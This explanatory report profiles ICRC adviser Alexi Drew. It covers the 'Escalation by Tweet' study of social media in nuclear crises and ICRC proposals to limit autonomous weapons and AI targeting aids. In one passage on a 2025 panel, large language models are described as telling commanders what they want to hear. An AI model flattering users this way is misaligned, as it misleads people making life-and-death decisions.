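# Alexi Drew on military AI and international security

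## Who is Alexi Drew, and what have they worked on?

Alexi Drew is a technology policy adviser at the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the Geneva-based humanitarian organisation that works to protect people in war. Drew trained in international relations and researched cyber security and disinformation (false information spread to deceive) before joining the ICRC. Drew's main publication, written with Heather Williams, is *Escalation by Tweet*, a King's College London report on Twitter and international crises. Through the ICRC post, Drew has since joined the debate over artificial intelligence in armed conflict, on which the organisation has its own positions.

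### Career

Drew earned a first degree in politics, philosophy and economics at the University of East Anglia in 2011, followed by a master's in transnational security studies (2012) and a doctorate in politics and international relations (2018) at Royal Holloway, University of London. The dates come from Drew's author profile at The Conversation, a news site where academics write for the public. The profile also lists a lectureship at Charles University in Prague from 2018 and a post as research associate at the Centre for Science and Security Studies at King's College London.

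At the King's centre, scientists work with specialists in politics, international relations and history. The EU Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Consortium's *King's College London* lists weapons proliferation, disarmament, verification and nuclear security among the centre's subjects. Drew's stated interests at the time were cyber security, disinformation, AI and autonomous weapons, none of them specifically nuclear. Much of the nuclear material in *Escalation by Tweet* therefore probably came from the centre and from Williams. The profile gives no start date for the King's post, but the project behind the report was funded from September 2018 to April 2020, according to King's College London's *Twitter Escalation*.

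Drew reportedly also worked at RAND Europe, the European arm of the American research organisation RAND, which describes itself as an independent, not-for-profit policy institute. This is the least well-supported job in the record, as neither of Drew's two public profiles mentions it. Without a dated RAND report under Drew's name, we can't reliably say what the work involved.

The evidence for Drew's ICRC post is much firmer. Drew held it by the end of October 2023, when the organisation quoted "Dr Alexi Drew, ICRC technology policy adviser" after a discussion at Chatham House, the London foreign-policy institute. ICRC's *Artificial intelligence and humanitarianism at Chatham House event* dates the discussion to the Monday of the week Britain hosted its AI Safety Summit. Elrha's *Alexi Drew*, an undated profile from a charity that supports research and innovation in humanitarian aid, describes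 Drew as more than a year into the job. It also lists a seat on the Cyber Technology External Advisory Group of the UK Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, and mentoring for Girl Security, a nonprofit that supports young women in security careers. The British government created that department in February 2023, so the advisory role cannot have existed under its present name before then.

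### Research on cyber operations and emerging technology

Drew's doctoral thesis dealt with norms for the capabilities behind cyber operations, and how states and non-state actors construct those norms. Cyber operations use computer networks to spy on, disrupt or damage an adversary's systems or data. Norms are shared expectations about acceptable conduct, which may or may not become law. In 2015, for example, a group of government experts at the United Nations agreed that states should not knowingly use cyber operations to damage another country's critical infrastructure. The agreement was voluntary, and no court enforces it. If it works at all, it is because governments expect some diplomatic consequences for ignoring it.

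Non-state actors matter here because private companies build and run most of the networks that states attack and defend. Some have tried to shape the rules directly. In 2017, Microsoft called for a "Digital Geneva Convention" that would commit governments to protect civilians from cyber attack in peacetime. Whether companies should have such a role is disputed. They often see an attack before any government does, and they can repair the flaw that made it possible. But they have products to sell, and no company can bind a state by treaty.

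Drew kept working on this problem after the doctorate. At King's, Drew's listed interests included industry's growing role in setting international norms and "multi-stakeholder" approaches to stability in cyberspace, in which companies and civil society take part alongside governments. Elrha's later profile adds platform governance, the rules by which online services manage what their users do. These interests all concern who writes the rules for a technology that governments use but do not wholly control.

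It is harder to establish how Drew would answer that question. The thesis is the only work on cyber operations that either profile describes, and the description gives its subject but not its evidence or conclusions. Elrha credits Drew with "multiple publications on cyber and related technologies" but names none. Similarly, Drew listed autonomous weapons as a research interest while still at King's, so the interest predates the ICRC job, but the listing doesn't state a position on them.

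### The vocabulary of the field

International humanitarian law (IHL) limits how wars are fought, including whom and what the parties may attack. It binds every side, regardless of who started the war. Among other things, commanders must distinguish civilians from fighters, and must not launch an attack if they expect it to cause civilian harm that is excessive in relation to the military advantage. Both duties require judgement about a particular place and moment, which is why lawyers care so much about how far machines are involved.

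An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, selects targets and applies force to them without further human intervention. The software can be simple or sophisticated. The US Navy's Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that defends ships against incoming missiles, meets this definition even though it entered service in 1980, long before modern machine learning. When the crew switches it to automatic, it detects, tracks and fires on missiles without waiting for another order.

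An AI decision-support system is software that uses AI to inform a human military decision, for example by proposing targets or estimating civilian harm. It leaves the decision with a person, at least formally. The American Maven Smart System picks out possible targets in satellite and drone imagery and presents them to military staff, who decide what to do about them. But an officer who approves a long list of proposals at a few seconds apiece exercises very little judgement, even though the decisions are formally theirs. This concern is behind the phrase "human control and judgement", which means the requirement that people, not machines, make the decisions that the law demands when armed forces use force.

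The ICRC treats decision-support software separately. On 8 October 2026 it published its *Frequently asked questions* (2026) on the subject and a companion set on AI and cyber operations, the field in which Drew earned a doctorate.

In the study of crises, escalation is a rise in the intensity or scope of a conflict, whether intended or not. A conflict grows in intensity when a border skirmish turns into an exchange of air strikes, and in scope when it draws in a third country. The King's project on Twitter focused especially on unintended escalation.

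Strategic stability means that nuclear-armed states have little incentive to strike first or to escalate in a crisis. It depends heavily on each side's confidence that it could still retaliate after being attacked. A cyber operation against the networks that carry launch orders could weaken that confidence even if the intruder only meant to spy, because the defender may be unable to tell spying from an attack in time.

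### Speaking for the ICRC

The ICRC, founded in 1863, promotes respect for IHL and assists victims of war. The Geneva Internet Platform's *International Committee of the Red Cross* describes it as independent and neutral. ICRC delegates can visit prisoners of war and cross front lines only while the warring parties trust them not to take sides. A careless public remark by an employee about one army's conduct could put that access at risk. For the same reason, the organisation prefers to raise violations privately with the responsible party. It does speak out in some circumstances, but ICRC's *Frequently asked questions* (2026) on confidentiality gives its position that the confidential approach saves lives.

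An adviser's public statements have to fit within these limits. After the Chatham House event, Drew urged those discussing AI, at the summit and afterwards, to consider people in conflict zones, and prefaced the point with "From the ICRC's point of view". The article quoting Drew also warns that military AI is developing "at incredible speed", in some cases faster than governments can agree on rules for it. Robert Mardini, then the ICRC's director general, had used almost the same sentence in an interview that the ICRC (2023) published that July, so the warning was evidently a settled ICRC position before the event. Drew may well have helped to shape it, since advising on policy is the job, but the published wording does not show who contributed what.

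Academics, by contrast, can publish in a personal capacity. *Joe Devanny*, a contributor's note on the American national-security site Lawfare, describes Devanny as a senior lecturer at King's who writes "in his personal capacity". Such a scholar can criticise a named government, or change their mind in print, without committing the university to anything. Drew had that freedom at King's but still worked with outside funding. The US Department of Defense and the Carnegie Corporation of New York together paid $175,000 for the Twitter project, and its report addressed its recommendations to the US government. Those recommendations are still much better evidence of what Drew thought than any sentence presented as the ICRC's point of view.

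## How could social media posts escalate a crisis between nuclear powers?

Drew's fullest answer is *Escalation by Tweet* (Williams and Drew, 2020), a report co-written with Heather Williams, an arms-control specialist then lecturing at King's. It begins with what Williams and Drew call a paradox. Tweets by American officials may help foreign governments understand Washington better, but they can also confuse those governments and may even give an adversary a reason to escalate. According to B&T's *Refrain From Tweeting During Crises*, a trade-press article that quotes the report, Williams and Drew thought Twitter was unlikely to start a crisis by itself. They worried that tweets could "enable or accelerate" a crisis already under way.

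### How the project worked

The report covers crises from 2018 to 2020, some of which involved nuclear-armed states. The project combined data on tweets with an expert workshop and a "Twitter wargame". The MacArthur Foundation calls the report "MacArthur-supported", but King's lists only the Defense Department and Carnegie as funders.

In May 2019 the team held a one-day workshop for academics and practitioners from countries including Estonia, Russia, the United States and China. According to King's College London, the team also ran the first of two simulations that month. Three groups of master's students took part, each with expert facilitators from academia, industry or politics. The team used the first simulation to refine the second, which it ran in May 2020, two months before the report came out.

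Games like these are good for finding unforeseen ways for a crisis to go wrong, but they are much weaker evidence of how likely each one is. A student playing a president has no election to win, and no intelligence service to say that a rumour is false. King's describes how the team set up the games but not how they ended, so most of the evidence has to come from the real crises.

### Why a web and not a ladder

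Williams and Drew argue that escalation now looks more like a complex web than the ladder strategists have pictured since the 1960s. The American nuclear theorist Herman Kahn drew the ladder that decade with 44 rungs, from a minor dispute to all-out nuclear war. A ladder suggests two governments that each know roughly which rung they are on and decide whether to climb.

A president's tweet reaches allies, voters and journalists as well as the adversary, whereas a diplomatic note goes from one government to another, usually in private. Any of these readers can repeat or distort the tweet, and the adversary may then see an angrier version on its own television news. People whom neither government controls can therefore make a crisis worse, and the crisis can skip stages of escalation.

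The web is probably a more accurate picture of escalation than the ladder, but it is less useful for prediction. The ladder implies a particular next step, whereas almost any outcome is compatible with a web. For the web to be of practical use, we need to know which routes through it matter.

### Three routes to escalation

Williams (2020) described three routes to escalation in *Last week's Twitter hack could have been much, much worse*. Williams was the sole author of the article, which appeared on 21 July, six days after the report.

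Social media posts can escalate a crisis even when nobody wants them to. A leader may write something for voters at home that a foreign government reads as a message to itself, and that government then responds to a threat the leader never meant to make. Williams calls this "collateral messaging". When President Donald Trump called the North Korean leader Kim Jong Un "Little Rocket Man", he probably wanted to look strong to Americans, but North Korea would have taken it as baiting. If a leader tweets all day, foreign officials will also struggle to tell which tweets reflect policy.

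Williams later wrote *Changing the Narrative* (Freedman and Williams, 2023) with Lawrence Freedman, a historian of strategy. It studies information campaigns in four recent crises. Their example of a tweet that accidentally escalated a dispute is from August 2018, when Chrystia Freeland, Canada's foreign minister, tweeted alarm at the imprisonment of the Saudi activist Samar Badawi. Freedman and Williams say Freeland was writing for a Canadian audience, but Saudi Arabia expelled the Canadian ambassador, halted flights and recalled its students from Canada. The quarrel never became military, and the Saudis did not carry out all their threats. I hesitate to blame Twitter for much of the quarrel.

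A former Saudi information minister complained that Canada was interfering in the kingdom's domestic affairs, and a press release would have conveyed the complaint equally well.

The King's team took its nuclear example from a novel by the arms-control expert Jeffrey Lewis. National Defense University's *Spotlight Seminar* (2019), which announces a talk on the project, opens with the story. In it, North Korean air defences shoot down a South Korean airliner after mistaking it for a military plane. South Korea fires a few conventional missiles in return, without consulting Washington. Trump then tweets that "Little Rocket Man" won't be a bother for much longer, and Kim concludes that an attack on the regime has begun and launches nuclear weapons. The tweet is disastrous only because missiles are already landing and Trump has been taunting Kim for months. Freedman and Williams think the underlying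 problem is a leader who can make inflammatory statements without taking advice. They also describe a real near miss, in which Trump planned to tweet an order for the families of American troops to leave South Korea but dropped the idea after objections. North Korea would probably have read the order as a sign of imminent attack.

A government may also escalate on purpose. Williams imagines a conflict between NATO and Russia in which Russia spreads false stories on Twitter, and Americans who believe them demand military intervention. It isn't obvious why Russia would want to provoke a stronger opponent, though it might hope to divide NATO or make the United States look like the aggressor. Freedman and Williams found that foreign or anonymous sources rarely change people's minds, and that information campaigns work better at home. If so, the greater danger may be that a government stirs up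 its own public and then finds it hard to back down.

Hackers or other outsiders could push two governments towards war without working for either. King's happened to release the report on the day that hackers took over the Twitter accounts of Joe Biden, Elon Musk and other well-known users to run a bitcoin scam, according to Axios' *Tweeting our way to a nuclear war* (2020). The hackers said they had paid a Twitter employee for access. Writing just after the hack, Williams asked what might have happened if they had wanted a war instead of money, and had tweeted from the account of US Strategic Command, which runs America's nuclear forces.

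For such a hoax to work, the adversary would have to believe the tweet and act before anyone corrected it. Nuclear-armed states have other ways to check whether an attack is coming, including radar and direct calls. In March 2021 the Strategic Command account posted a line of gibberish typed by its manager's small child, which caused little beyond embarrassment. A plausible threat during a crisis would be much harder to dismiss. Even a government that recognised the fake might blame its rival for it, since observers often can't tell whether a state or an outside group is running automated accounts.

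Outsiders can also do harm unintentionally. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists article *How nongovernmental entities are tailoring their outreach to address nuclear escalation* warns that independent groups lack full information and can spread mistaken findings during a crisis.

### The US-Iran crisis of January 2020

On 3 January 2020, an American drone strike in Baghdad killed Qasem Soleimani, Iran's most powerful general. Williams counted more than 181 tweets by Trump during the ten-day crisis, 69 of them about Iran. Mohammad Javad Zarif, Iran's foreign minister, tweeted about the crisis 12 times. An official in Tehran who wanted to follow American policy on Twitter had to pick out the 69 tweets about Iran and then decide which to take seriously.

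On 3 January, by contrast, Secretary of State Mike Pompeo sent 23 tweets about talks with allies and the American desire for a peaceful resolution. The next day, Trump tweeted that the United States had targeted 52 Iranian sites and would hit them very hard if Iran attacked Americans. Williams describes all 52 as cultural sites, but Trump's tweet described only some of them as important to Iranian culture. The threat was still alarming, because international humanitarian law protects cultural property.

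Williams asks which of the two men Iranians were supposed to believe, but counting tweets can't tell us what Iran's leaders concluded. They had an obvious reason to retaliate whatever Trump or Pompeo wrote, and on 8 January they fired missiles at Iraqi bases that housed American troops. Zarif then tweeted that Iran had concluded its response and did not seek war, and both sides stood down. Freedman and Williams also cite press reports that a private Swiss channel helped to defuse the crisis. Twitter may well have added to the confusion early on, but it also gave Iran a quick way to signal that its retaliation was over.

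Hours after the missile attack, an Iranian air-defence crew mistook a Ukrainian airliner leaving Tehran for a hostile target and shot it down, killing all 176 people on board. It was the deadliest mistake of those days, and it had nothing to do with Twitter. Lewis's novel begins with almost the same error.

Iran also had no nuclear weapons, so this crisis is an imperfect guide to how two nuclear powers would behave. The India-Pakistan crisis of February 2019, another of Freedman and Williams's cases, comes closer. After a suicide bomber killed about 40 Indian paramilitaries in Kashmir, India bombed a target inside Pakistan, and Pakistan's army spokesman broke the news on Twitter. But the bombing and the air strike did far more to escalate that crisis than anything people wrote about them.

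### Is the United States especially vulnerable?

The King's report describes the United States as "asymmetrically vulnerable" to disinformation on Twitter. Williams's evidence is that about 20% of Americans used the platform, compared with 6% of Russians and 1% of Indians. Williams concluded from this that Americans were more likely than any other nationality to read tweets.

That goes too far. Freedman and Williams later put the number of users at about 65 million in the United States, 52 million in Japan and 16 million in the United Kingdom. That is roughly 20% of Americans, more than 40% of Japanese and 24% of Britons. The comparison with America's adversaries holds up better. China, Iran and North Korea all block the platform, yet Iranian leaders use it. They can speak directly to Americans, while American officials have no equally easy way to reach ordinary Iranians.

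Even so, these figures only measure exposure. Before a false story can affect a nuclear crisis, people have to see it, believe it and care enough to put pressure on the president, who then has to give way. Any of these steps could fail to happen. A large audience also includes more people who can spot a fake. To show that Americans' use of Twitter makes war more likely, researchers would need to show how particular stories influenced decisions, perhaps through official records or interviews with those involved.

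### Are most tweets just "cheap talk"?

A year before the report came out, the King's team gave a more reassuring account of its research. According to the 2019 seminar announcement, social media is less escalatory than the media and think tanks often suggest, because people usually interpret tweets through what they already believe. The Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington hosted a talk, and its summary, *Mean Tweets*, calls most tweets "cheap talk".

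In game theory, cheap talk is a message that requires no sacrifice from the sender and does not commit them to anything. According to the USC Center on Public Diplomacy, a signal is more reliable when producing it requires a sacrifice. Moving an aircraft carrier is expensive, and a leader who makes a public threat may lose support by failing to carry it out. Most tweets involve neither that expense nor that political risk, so an adversary has little reason to act on them.

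This is compatible with the final report, although the emphasis is different. The early summary already included the possibility that tweets could escalate a crisis under certain conditions by affecting how leaders make decisions. For *Cheap Tweets*, Harris and Lin-Greenberg (2024) ran survey experiments with foreign-policy experts in the United States, India and Singapore, and with the American public. They generally found no significant difference in credibility between threats made on social media and threats made through traditional channels. MIT News reports that a slight majority of those who read a tweet later identified it as a White House press release. The results suggest that a president can't count on others to treat a tweet as mere talk, although the respondents were not leaders in a crisis.

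Freedman and Williams are more sceptical about information campaigns in general. They conclude that a tweet alone cannot escalate a crisis, and that there is little evidence so far that such campaigns are as influential as military and economic power. They found little hard evidence that even Russia's and China's large efforts had made much material difference, with Russia's interference in the 2016 US election as the main exception. These are Williams's later views, which Drew may not share.

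Freedman and Williams have strong evidence about what usually happens, but weaker evidence about rare disasters. None of their four cases ended in nuclear war, though four cases are too few to rule out a risk of, say, one in a hundred per crisis. They accept that a particular message might have a disproportionate effect. Given how bad a nuclear war would be, modest precautions could be worthwhile even if nearly all tweets are harmless.

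### What did Williams and Drew recommend?

Most of their advice was about preparation. They wanted the US government to agree on good practice for social media across its agencies, with the Defense Department organising the work. They also wanted the government to plan how to coordinate tweets in a crisis and build resilience to disinformation, because there might be no time for either once a crisis began. They advised leaders to stop tweeting during a crisis and rely on official statements, which governments could still share on Twitter.

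The report also urged Twitter to identify disinformation campaigns. In the later article, Williams criticised the company for freezing more than 300,000 verified accounts after the July 2020 hack. Williams thought the freeze was necessary at the time, but that a blanket shutdown could be dangerous in a crisis, when people rely more on social media. During the electoral crisis in Côte d'Ivoire in 2010 and 2011, for example, Twitter helped direct humanitarian aid. Williams wanted the company to prepare a more careful response and share what it had learned from the hack.

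The advice to stop tweeting seems right to me as a default, though the reason is not that official statements are less threatening.

Harris and Lin-Greenberg's results suggest that readers find press releases and tweets equally credible. If so, a reckless press release is as dangerous as a reckless tweet. But officials normally check a press release before it goes out, which gives them a chance to object, as someone did to the order to evacuate families from South Korea.

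The plan's obvious weakness is that it depends on the leader. Agency guidelines can restrain a press officer at the State Department, but they can't stop a president from tweeting. In 2020, most of the worrying examples came from President Trump, who would also have had to accept the advice. Silence is also risky, since a rival may be waiting for reassurance. An official statement like Zarif's message of 8 January would have provided the same reassurance, provided that the government could issue it as quickly.

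### The 2026 war with Iran, and AI

The war that the United States and Israel fought with Iran in 2026 offers some newer evidence on deliberate campaigns. CSIS's *How to Lose an Information War in 10 Days* reports that Iranian-linked accounts flooded social media with false claims of battlefield success and with deepfakes, which are realistic fake images, video or audio made with AI. But the aim differed greatly from the one in Williams's Russian scenario. CSIS's *Tapping into America's Distaste for Forever Wars* describes a campaign to erode support for the war by making it more politically damaging, so that Americans would demand less fighting rather than more.

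Much of the Iranian material was mockery. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, when Trump demanded that Iran open the Strait of Hormuz, Iran replied that it had lost the keys. The Strategist's *What to learn from Iran's outperformance in its meme war* argues that such jokes also reached people with no firm opinion on the war. But ASL19's *Inside the Influence Network of Iran's Diplomatic Missions on X* (2026) reports that on 28 April Britain summoned Iran's ambassador over an embassy post that allegedly encouraged violence among Iranians in the UK.

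All this concerns persuasion during a war that had already begun, so it is only weak evidence about whether a post could turn a crisis into a war. The fighting between India and Pakistan in May 2025 would be a better test, because both countries have nuclear weapons. Researchers would need to learn which posts reached the two governments and whether officials acted on them.

AI had entered the debate on nuclear risk by 2021, when Marina Favaro published a King's survey of 61 experts on emerging technologies, which covered deepfakes and AI-powered cyber operations. Drew did not write the survey and has no known publication on AI and nuclear weapons, so we can't say how Drew thinks AI affects strategic stability. Convincing fakes would help a government or a group of hackers that wanted to provoke a crisis. They would matter less if the crisis started with a genuine message from a leader, as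 it did in most of Williams's examples.

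## What limits on military AI does the ICRC seek, and what has Drew said about them?

Drew's most detailed public remarks on military AI come from a panel in June 2025. Drew argued there that developers should build legal requirements into an AI system from the start, and that armies should not use systems that can't comply with the law. The ICRC's demands are more specific, especially on autonomous weapons. It wants a treaty that bans autonomous weapons that target people and restricts the rest, but governments meeting in Geneva in November 2026 could not agree to negotiate one.

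### Drew's remarks

Drew's earliest known comments on the subject came after the Chatham House discussion of 30 October 2023. Drew told the ICRC that hearing a range of views had helped people understand one another's positions. Drew took no position on any particular weapon. According to Chatham House's announcement, *Humanitarianism and global governance in the age of AI* (2023), the panel was to cover the humanitarian uses of AI as well as its harms. The announcement names no speakers, so Drew may have helped with the event without being on the panel.

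Drew went much further on 26 June 2025, speaking by video link to the Internet Governance Forum, an annual UN meeting held that year in Norway. The session belonged to the Roundtable for AI, Security and Ethics (RAISE), which the UN Institute for Disarmament Research set up with Microsoft in 2024 and which includes experts from China, Russia, the United States and other countries. In the transcript in dig.watch's *WS #123 Responsible AI in Security Governance Risks and Innovation* (2025), the moderator, Yasmin Afina, introduces Drew as RAISE's expert on managing AI over its whole life cycle. Drew called this "my crusade", which suggests some personal conviction as well as an employer's policy.

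Drew divided the AI life cycle into development, validation and deployment, and argued that governance has to be part of each stage because mistakes compound. Suppose an aid agency distributes help in a poor country using a model trained on data from rich ones. The model may favour the wrong groups, and testing it somewhere unlike that country won't reveal the problem. A rule about deployment can't fix the training data after people have already gone without aid.

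Drew argued that opacity is sometimes a choice. A developer may pick a complex proprietary model when a simpler one would work, and a buyer who had no part in the design then can't explain its outputs. Drew also worried that organisations would treat the stages as a checklist, then reuse the system for a new purpose without asking whether it was suitable.

Drew turned from aid to armed force in reply to Bagus Jatmiko, an Indonesian navy commander who researches AI. Jatmiko feared that commanders under pressure would want quick answers, and that AI would tell them what they hoped to hear. According to the captions in IGF's *WS 123 Responsible AI in Security Governance, Risks and Innovation* (2025), Drew agreed that this was a problem with large language models, which behave like "supportive, administrative assistants that say yes a lot". Drew wanted armies to take this into account when they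 write doctrine and decide whether to deploy such models. Drew also said that people who use a system should know how accurate it is and what its failures look like, so that they can decide whether to trust it, and that armies should not use a system that cannot comply with IHL.

Drew did not name any systems that would fail this test, but applied strictly, it could rule out many. An aid agency can usually test software in the district where it will work, but an army often doesn't know where it will fight next and can't test its software against the real enemy beforehand. The ICRC warns that AI is especially prone to fail when opponents tamper with its data or try to deceive it.

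George Aden Maggett, a judge on Egypt's Supreme Court, asked the panel who was responsible for reducing the risks when a few companies in powerful countries control the technology. Drew replied that everyone has some influence. Governments, for example, can refuse to buy systems that don't meet legal and ethical standards, even when a company keeps ownership and sells access as a service. This advice is practical for a defence ministry with a large budget, but it offers much less to a country whose civilians are under attack from a system that another government bought, which was closer to Maggett's concern.

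No signed article by Drew on military AI was found. Drew is not listed as a contributor to the ICRC's law and policy blog, where others have written at length about the subject. The positions below are therefore those of the ICRC or the people named.

### Which autonomous weapons would the ICRC ban?

The ICRC does not want to ban every autonomous weapon. Armies already use them against missiles, radars and warships, generally where there are no civilians and often under human supervision, according to an ICRC position paper (2026). The ICRC is concerned that armies are loosening these constraints just as swarms and AI targeting arrive.

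The ICRC set out its current demands in its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (August 2026). The CCW is the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons such as landmines and blinding lasers. Its expert group had drafted elements for possible rules on autonomous weapons. The ICRC thought the draft good enough to start negotiations, but wanted governments to keep some parts and add others.

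One part of the draft to keep was a ban on using autonomous weapons whose effects the user cannot anticipate and limit as IHL requires. IHL already forbids indiscriminate attacks, and a commander who can't predict what a weapon will hit can't direct it at a military target or estimate the harm to civilians. The draft therefore also required the weapons to be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable. A weapon that kept learning after testing would have trouble meeting that standard.

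The draft did not ban autonomous weapons that target people, and the ICRC asked for such a ban. The ICRC's proposed wording covers any weapon triggered by a person's "presence, proximity or contact", and any whose target profile (the pattern of sensor readings the weapon treats as a match) represents people.

The ICRC's main legal reason is that people change status in ways that objects don't. A soldier is a lawful target until they surrender or are too badly wounded to fight, after which IHL protects them. Software would have to recognise the change from a camera image, perhaps of someone lying still or raising their arms. The ICRC finds it hard to imagine realistic combat in which such weapons would not carry a significant risk of violations. It also expects the weapons to spread to police forces, armed groups and criminals. Human rights law lets the police use force only when absolutely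 necessary and as a last resort, which is difficult to judge from sensor data.

In its 2021 position on autonomous weapons, the ICRC also objected on ethical grounds to replacing human decisions about life and death with sensors and software. Unlike the legal argument, which depends on how well machines can read a battlefield and could weaken as they improve, this objection would still apply to a machine that never made a mistake. But a government that cares only about the number of wrongful deaths has little reason to accept it.

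### What limits would apply to the rest?

The ICRC would allow autonomous weapons to attack only "military objectives by nature", such as tanks, military radars and warships. Under existing law, an ordinary object can also become a military objective because of its location, use or intended purpose. The ICRC's example is a civilian bus that carries troops for a while and then goes back to carrying passengers. Unlike a warship, the bus is a lawful target only while it carries troops, but it looks the same to a camera throughout.

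The May and December 2025 versions of the expert group's text contained this restriction, but the July 2026 draft did not. The ICRC wanted it back so that a treaty would do more than restate existing IHL.

In its 2021 position, the ICRC also called for limits on how long an autonomous weapon operates, over what area and on what scale, so that people can exercise judgement about a specific attack. It suggested confining the weapons to places without civilians and wanted human supervisors who could step in and switch them off in time. The August paper also supports requirements over the weapon's life cycle, including tests in realistic and varied conditions. This fits closely with what Drew told the panel a year earlier, though Drew's name is not on the paper.

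A loitering munition shows how the limits would work together. It is a small aircraft with a warhead that circles until it finds something to attack. Suppose an army sends one to search a 50-square-kilometre valley for two hours and dive on anything its software recognises as a tank. Drone footage from that morning showed three enemy tanks and no civilians.

The ban on targeting people would not apply because the target profile is a tank, even if a crew is inside. A tank is also a military objective by nature. If the army changed the profile to trucks, it would break the ICRC's proposed rule, although existing law permits an attack on a truck full of ammunition. If the profile were a person with a rifle, the ban would apply however empty the valley was.

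The two hours are harder to deal with. An hour after launch, a column of refugees might enter the valley and pass one of the tanks. The munition would still dive, because it is programmed to attack tanks and has no instruction about refugees. The commander's judgement that the attack would not cause excessive civilian harm was based on a valley with no civilians in it. A 15-minute search of the two square kilometres around the tanks would leave far less time for the situation to change. No single time limit would suit every case, since much more can change in 15 minutes in a town than on the open sea.

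An operator watching the video could also call off the attack, but that requires a radio link, and enemy jamming of such links is one of the main reasons armies want autonomy. Real supervision would therefore deprive an army of some of the advantage it hoped to gain. This is probably a bigger obstacle to agreement than the wording of any definition.

### What if software advises and a person decides?

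None of these rules would cover an AI decision-support system, because a person still chooses whether to attack. The ICRC's *Artificial intelligence in military decision-making* (2024) warns that the way the software works can erode the judgement that person is supposed to exercise.

Speed is part of the problem. In April 2024 the magazine +972 reported that Israeli officers often spent about 20 seconds on each person that a program called Lavender had marked as a militant, although they knew the program was wrong in roughly one case in ten. The Israeli military denied using AI to identify terrorists and described the program as a database for analysts. If the report is right, an officer could approve 180 names in an hour without time to find out which 18 or so were wrong.

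More time would help only if the officer had something to check. When software gives a name and a score but no reasons, the officer can either accept the result or redo the analysis, which is the work the army bought the software to avoid. People also tend to defer to a machine that has usually been right. The ICRC lists this over-reliance among the risks of decision-support systems, along with their unreliability and unpredictability.

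The ICRC says AI should support human decisions and must not impair or replace them, since people remain legally responsible for the use of force. It asks technology companies to assess how armies might use their products and to avoid contributing to violations. It also discusses with them how to design systems that reduce civilian harm. It warns that companies' infrastructure or services can become lawful targets if a warring party uses them for military action.

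This is much vaguer than the ICRC's proposals on weapons. A treaty can ban a target profile fairly clearly, but it is hard to write a rule that makes an officer think. Even with a minimum review time, an officer could wait five minutes and then approve the strike. Drew's suggestions at the 2025 panel are more practical, particularly the advice to teach users how a system fails. But if an army adopts the software to strike more targets each day, its commanders will be under pressure to keep reviews short, however well trained their staff are.

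### Could military AI spare civilians?

People already make terrible mistakes in war. On 29 August 2021, an American drone strike in Kabul killed ten civilians, including seven children, after a team had followed an aid worker's car for hours, believing the driver was a terrorist. The US Air Force's inspector general blamed errors including confirmation bias, and found that a child was visible on the video two minutes before the launch. Software that only looked for children might have prevented the strike.

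AI could help commanders overcome cognitive limits and human fallibility, which could reduce civilian harm and improve compliance with IHL, according to *Will AI fundamentally alter how wars are initiated, fought and concluded* (2024), a post on the ICRC's blog that also warns of new risks. In *Algorithms of war* (2023), ICRC military adviser Ruben Stewart and legal adviser Georgia Hinds more critically examined the claims that AI would reduce civilian harm and that a faster tempo would be a benefit.

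The two claims conflict over tempo. Armies sometimes delay an attack to get a better look at a target, and AI could give them more time for this by handling routine work. It could equally help them attack sooner and more often. In Kabul, the Americans were looking for a white Toyota Corolla, and a program that matched cars to that description would have made them more confident in the wrong target.

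The strongest case for military AI is therefore for software that warns of civilians and leaves the choice of targets to people. A false alarm would make the army forgo an attack, which is less serious than the deaths of a family that software has wrongly identified as a target. A commander might still take the lack of a warning as proof that no civilians were there. Such a tool is compatible with the ICRC's principle that AI should support human judgement.

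The ICRC holds that new military technologies, including AI, often increase the risks to civilians. There is too little public evidence to settle whether it is right. Michael Karimian of Microsoft told the IGF panel that outsiders were relying on a small number of examples, some of them partly hearsay. A proper comparison would need error rates for similar strikes with and without AI, which armies have not published.

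Drew's own view was that governments do not have to choose between innovation and security, or between innovation and legal constraint. That seems right for a system that warns of civilians, since greater accuracy helps both the army and the people nearby. It's less convincing for the loitering munition under jamming, where the army would have to give up a capability to keep a person in control.

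### The Geneva decision of November 2026

In 2023 the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, and the ICRC's president, Mirjana Spoljaric, called for a binding treaty on autonomous weapons by 2026. They repeated the appeal on 25 August 2026, warning that the world was "dangerously close" to a future in which such weapons could target people (Larson, 2026, *World must rein in autonomous weapons*). By then a treaty could no longer be finished that year. The ICRC asked the CCW's review conference in November for a mandate to negotiate one in 2027.

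Russia blocked the agenda on Monday, the first day of the conference. By the middle of the week, 98 states supported a treaty, according to Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. But the CCW works by consensus, so any one of its 128 parties can block a decision. Russia refused to accept the word "negotiate" in the final report, according to Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*.

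On 21 November, governments agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" instead. They left its content and legal status open, and it could become a binding protocol only if a later meeting agrees. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* that the talks will run until 2028.

Løvold blames both the United States and Russia for blocking legal rules. Russia has long maintained that existing IHL is sufficient. The ICRC's example of a bus is a fair objection to Russia's position, because existing law lets an autonomous weapon attack objects whose status can change after launch.

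Ziegler (2026), in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*, described the outcome as a minimal agreement. Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of AI, called it "an empty agreement". It is some progress that the experts must now produce a text, but they must still do so by consensus, and the governments that objected to a binding treaty in November will take part.

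Supporters of a treaty could negotiate it outside the CCW without its opponents, as governments did to ban anti-personnel mines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. This produced much stronger rules, but the United States, Russia and China joined neither treaty. An autonomous-weapons treaty without those three would not bind some of the armies most likely to use the weapons, though it might still make them harder to sell and more embarrassing to use.
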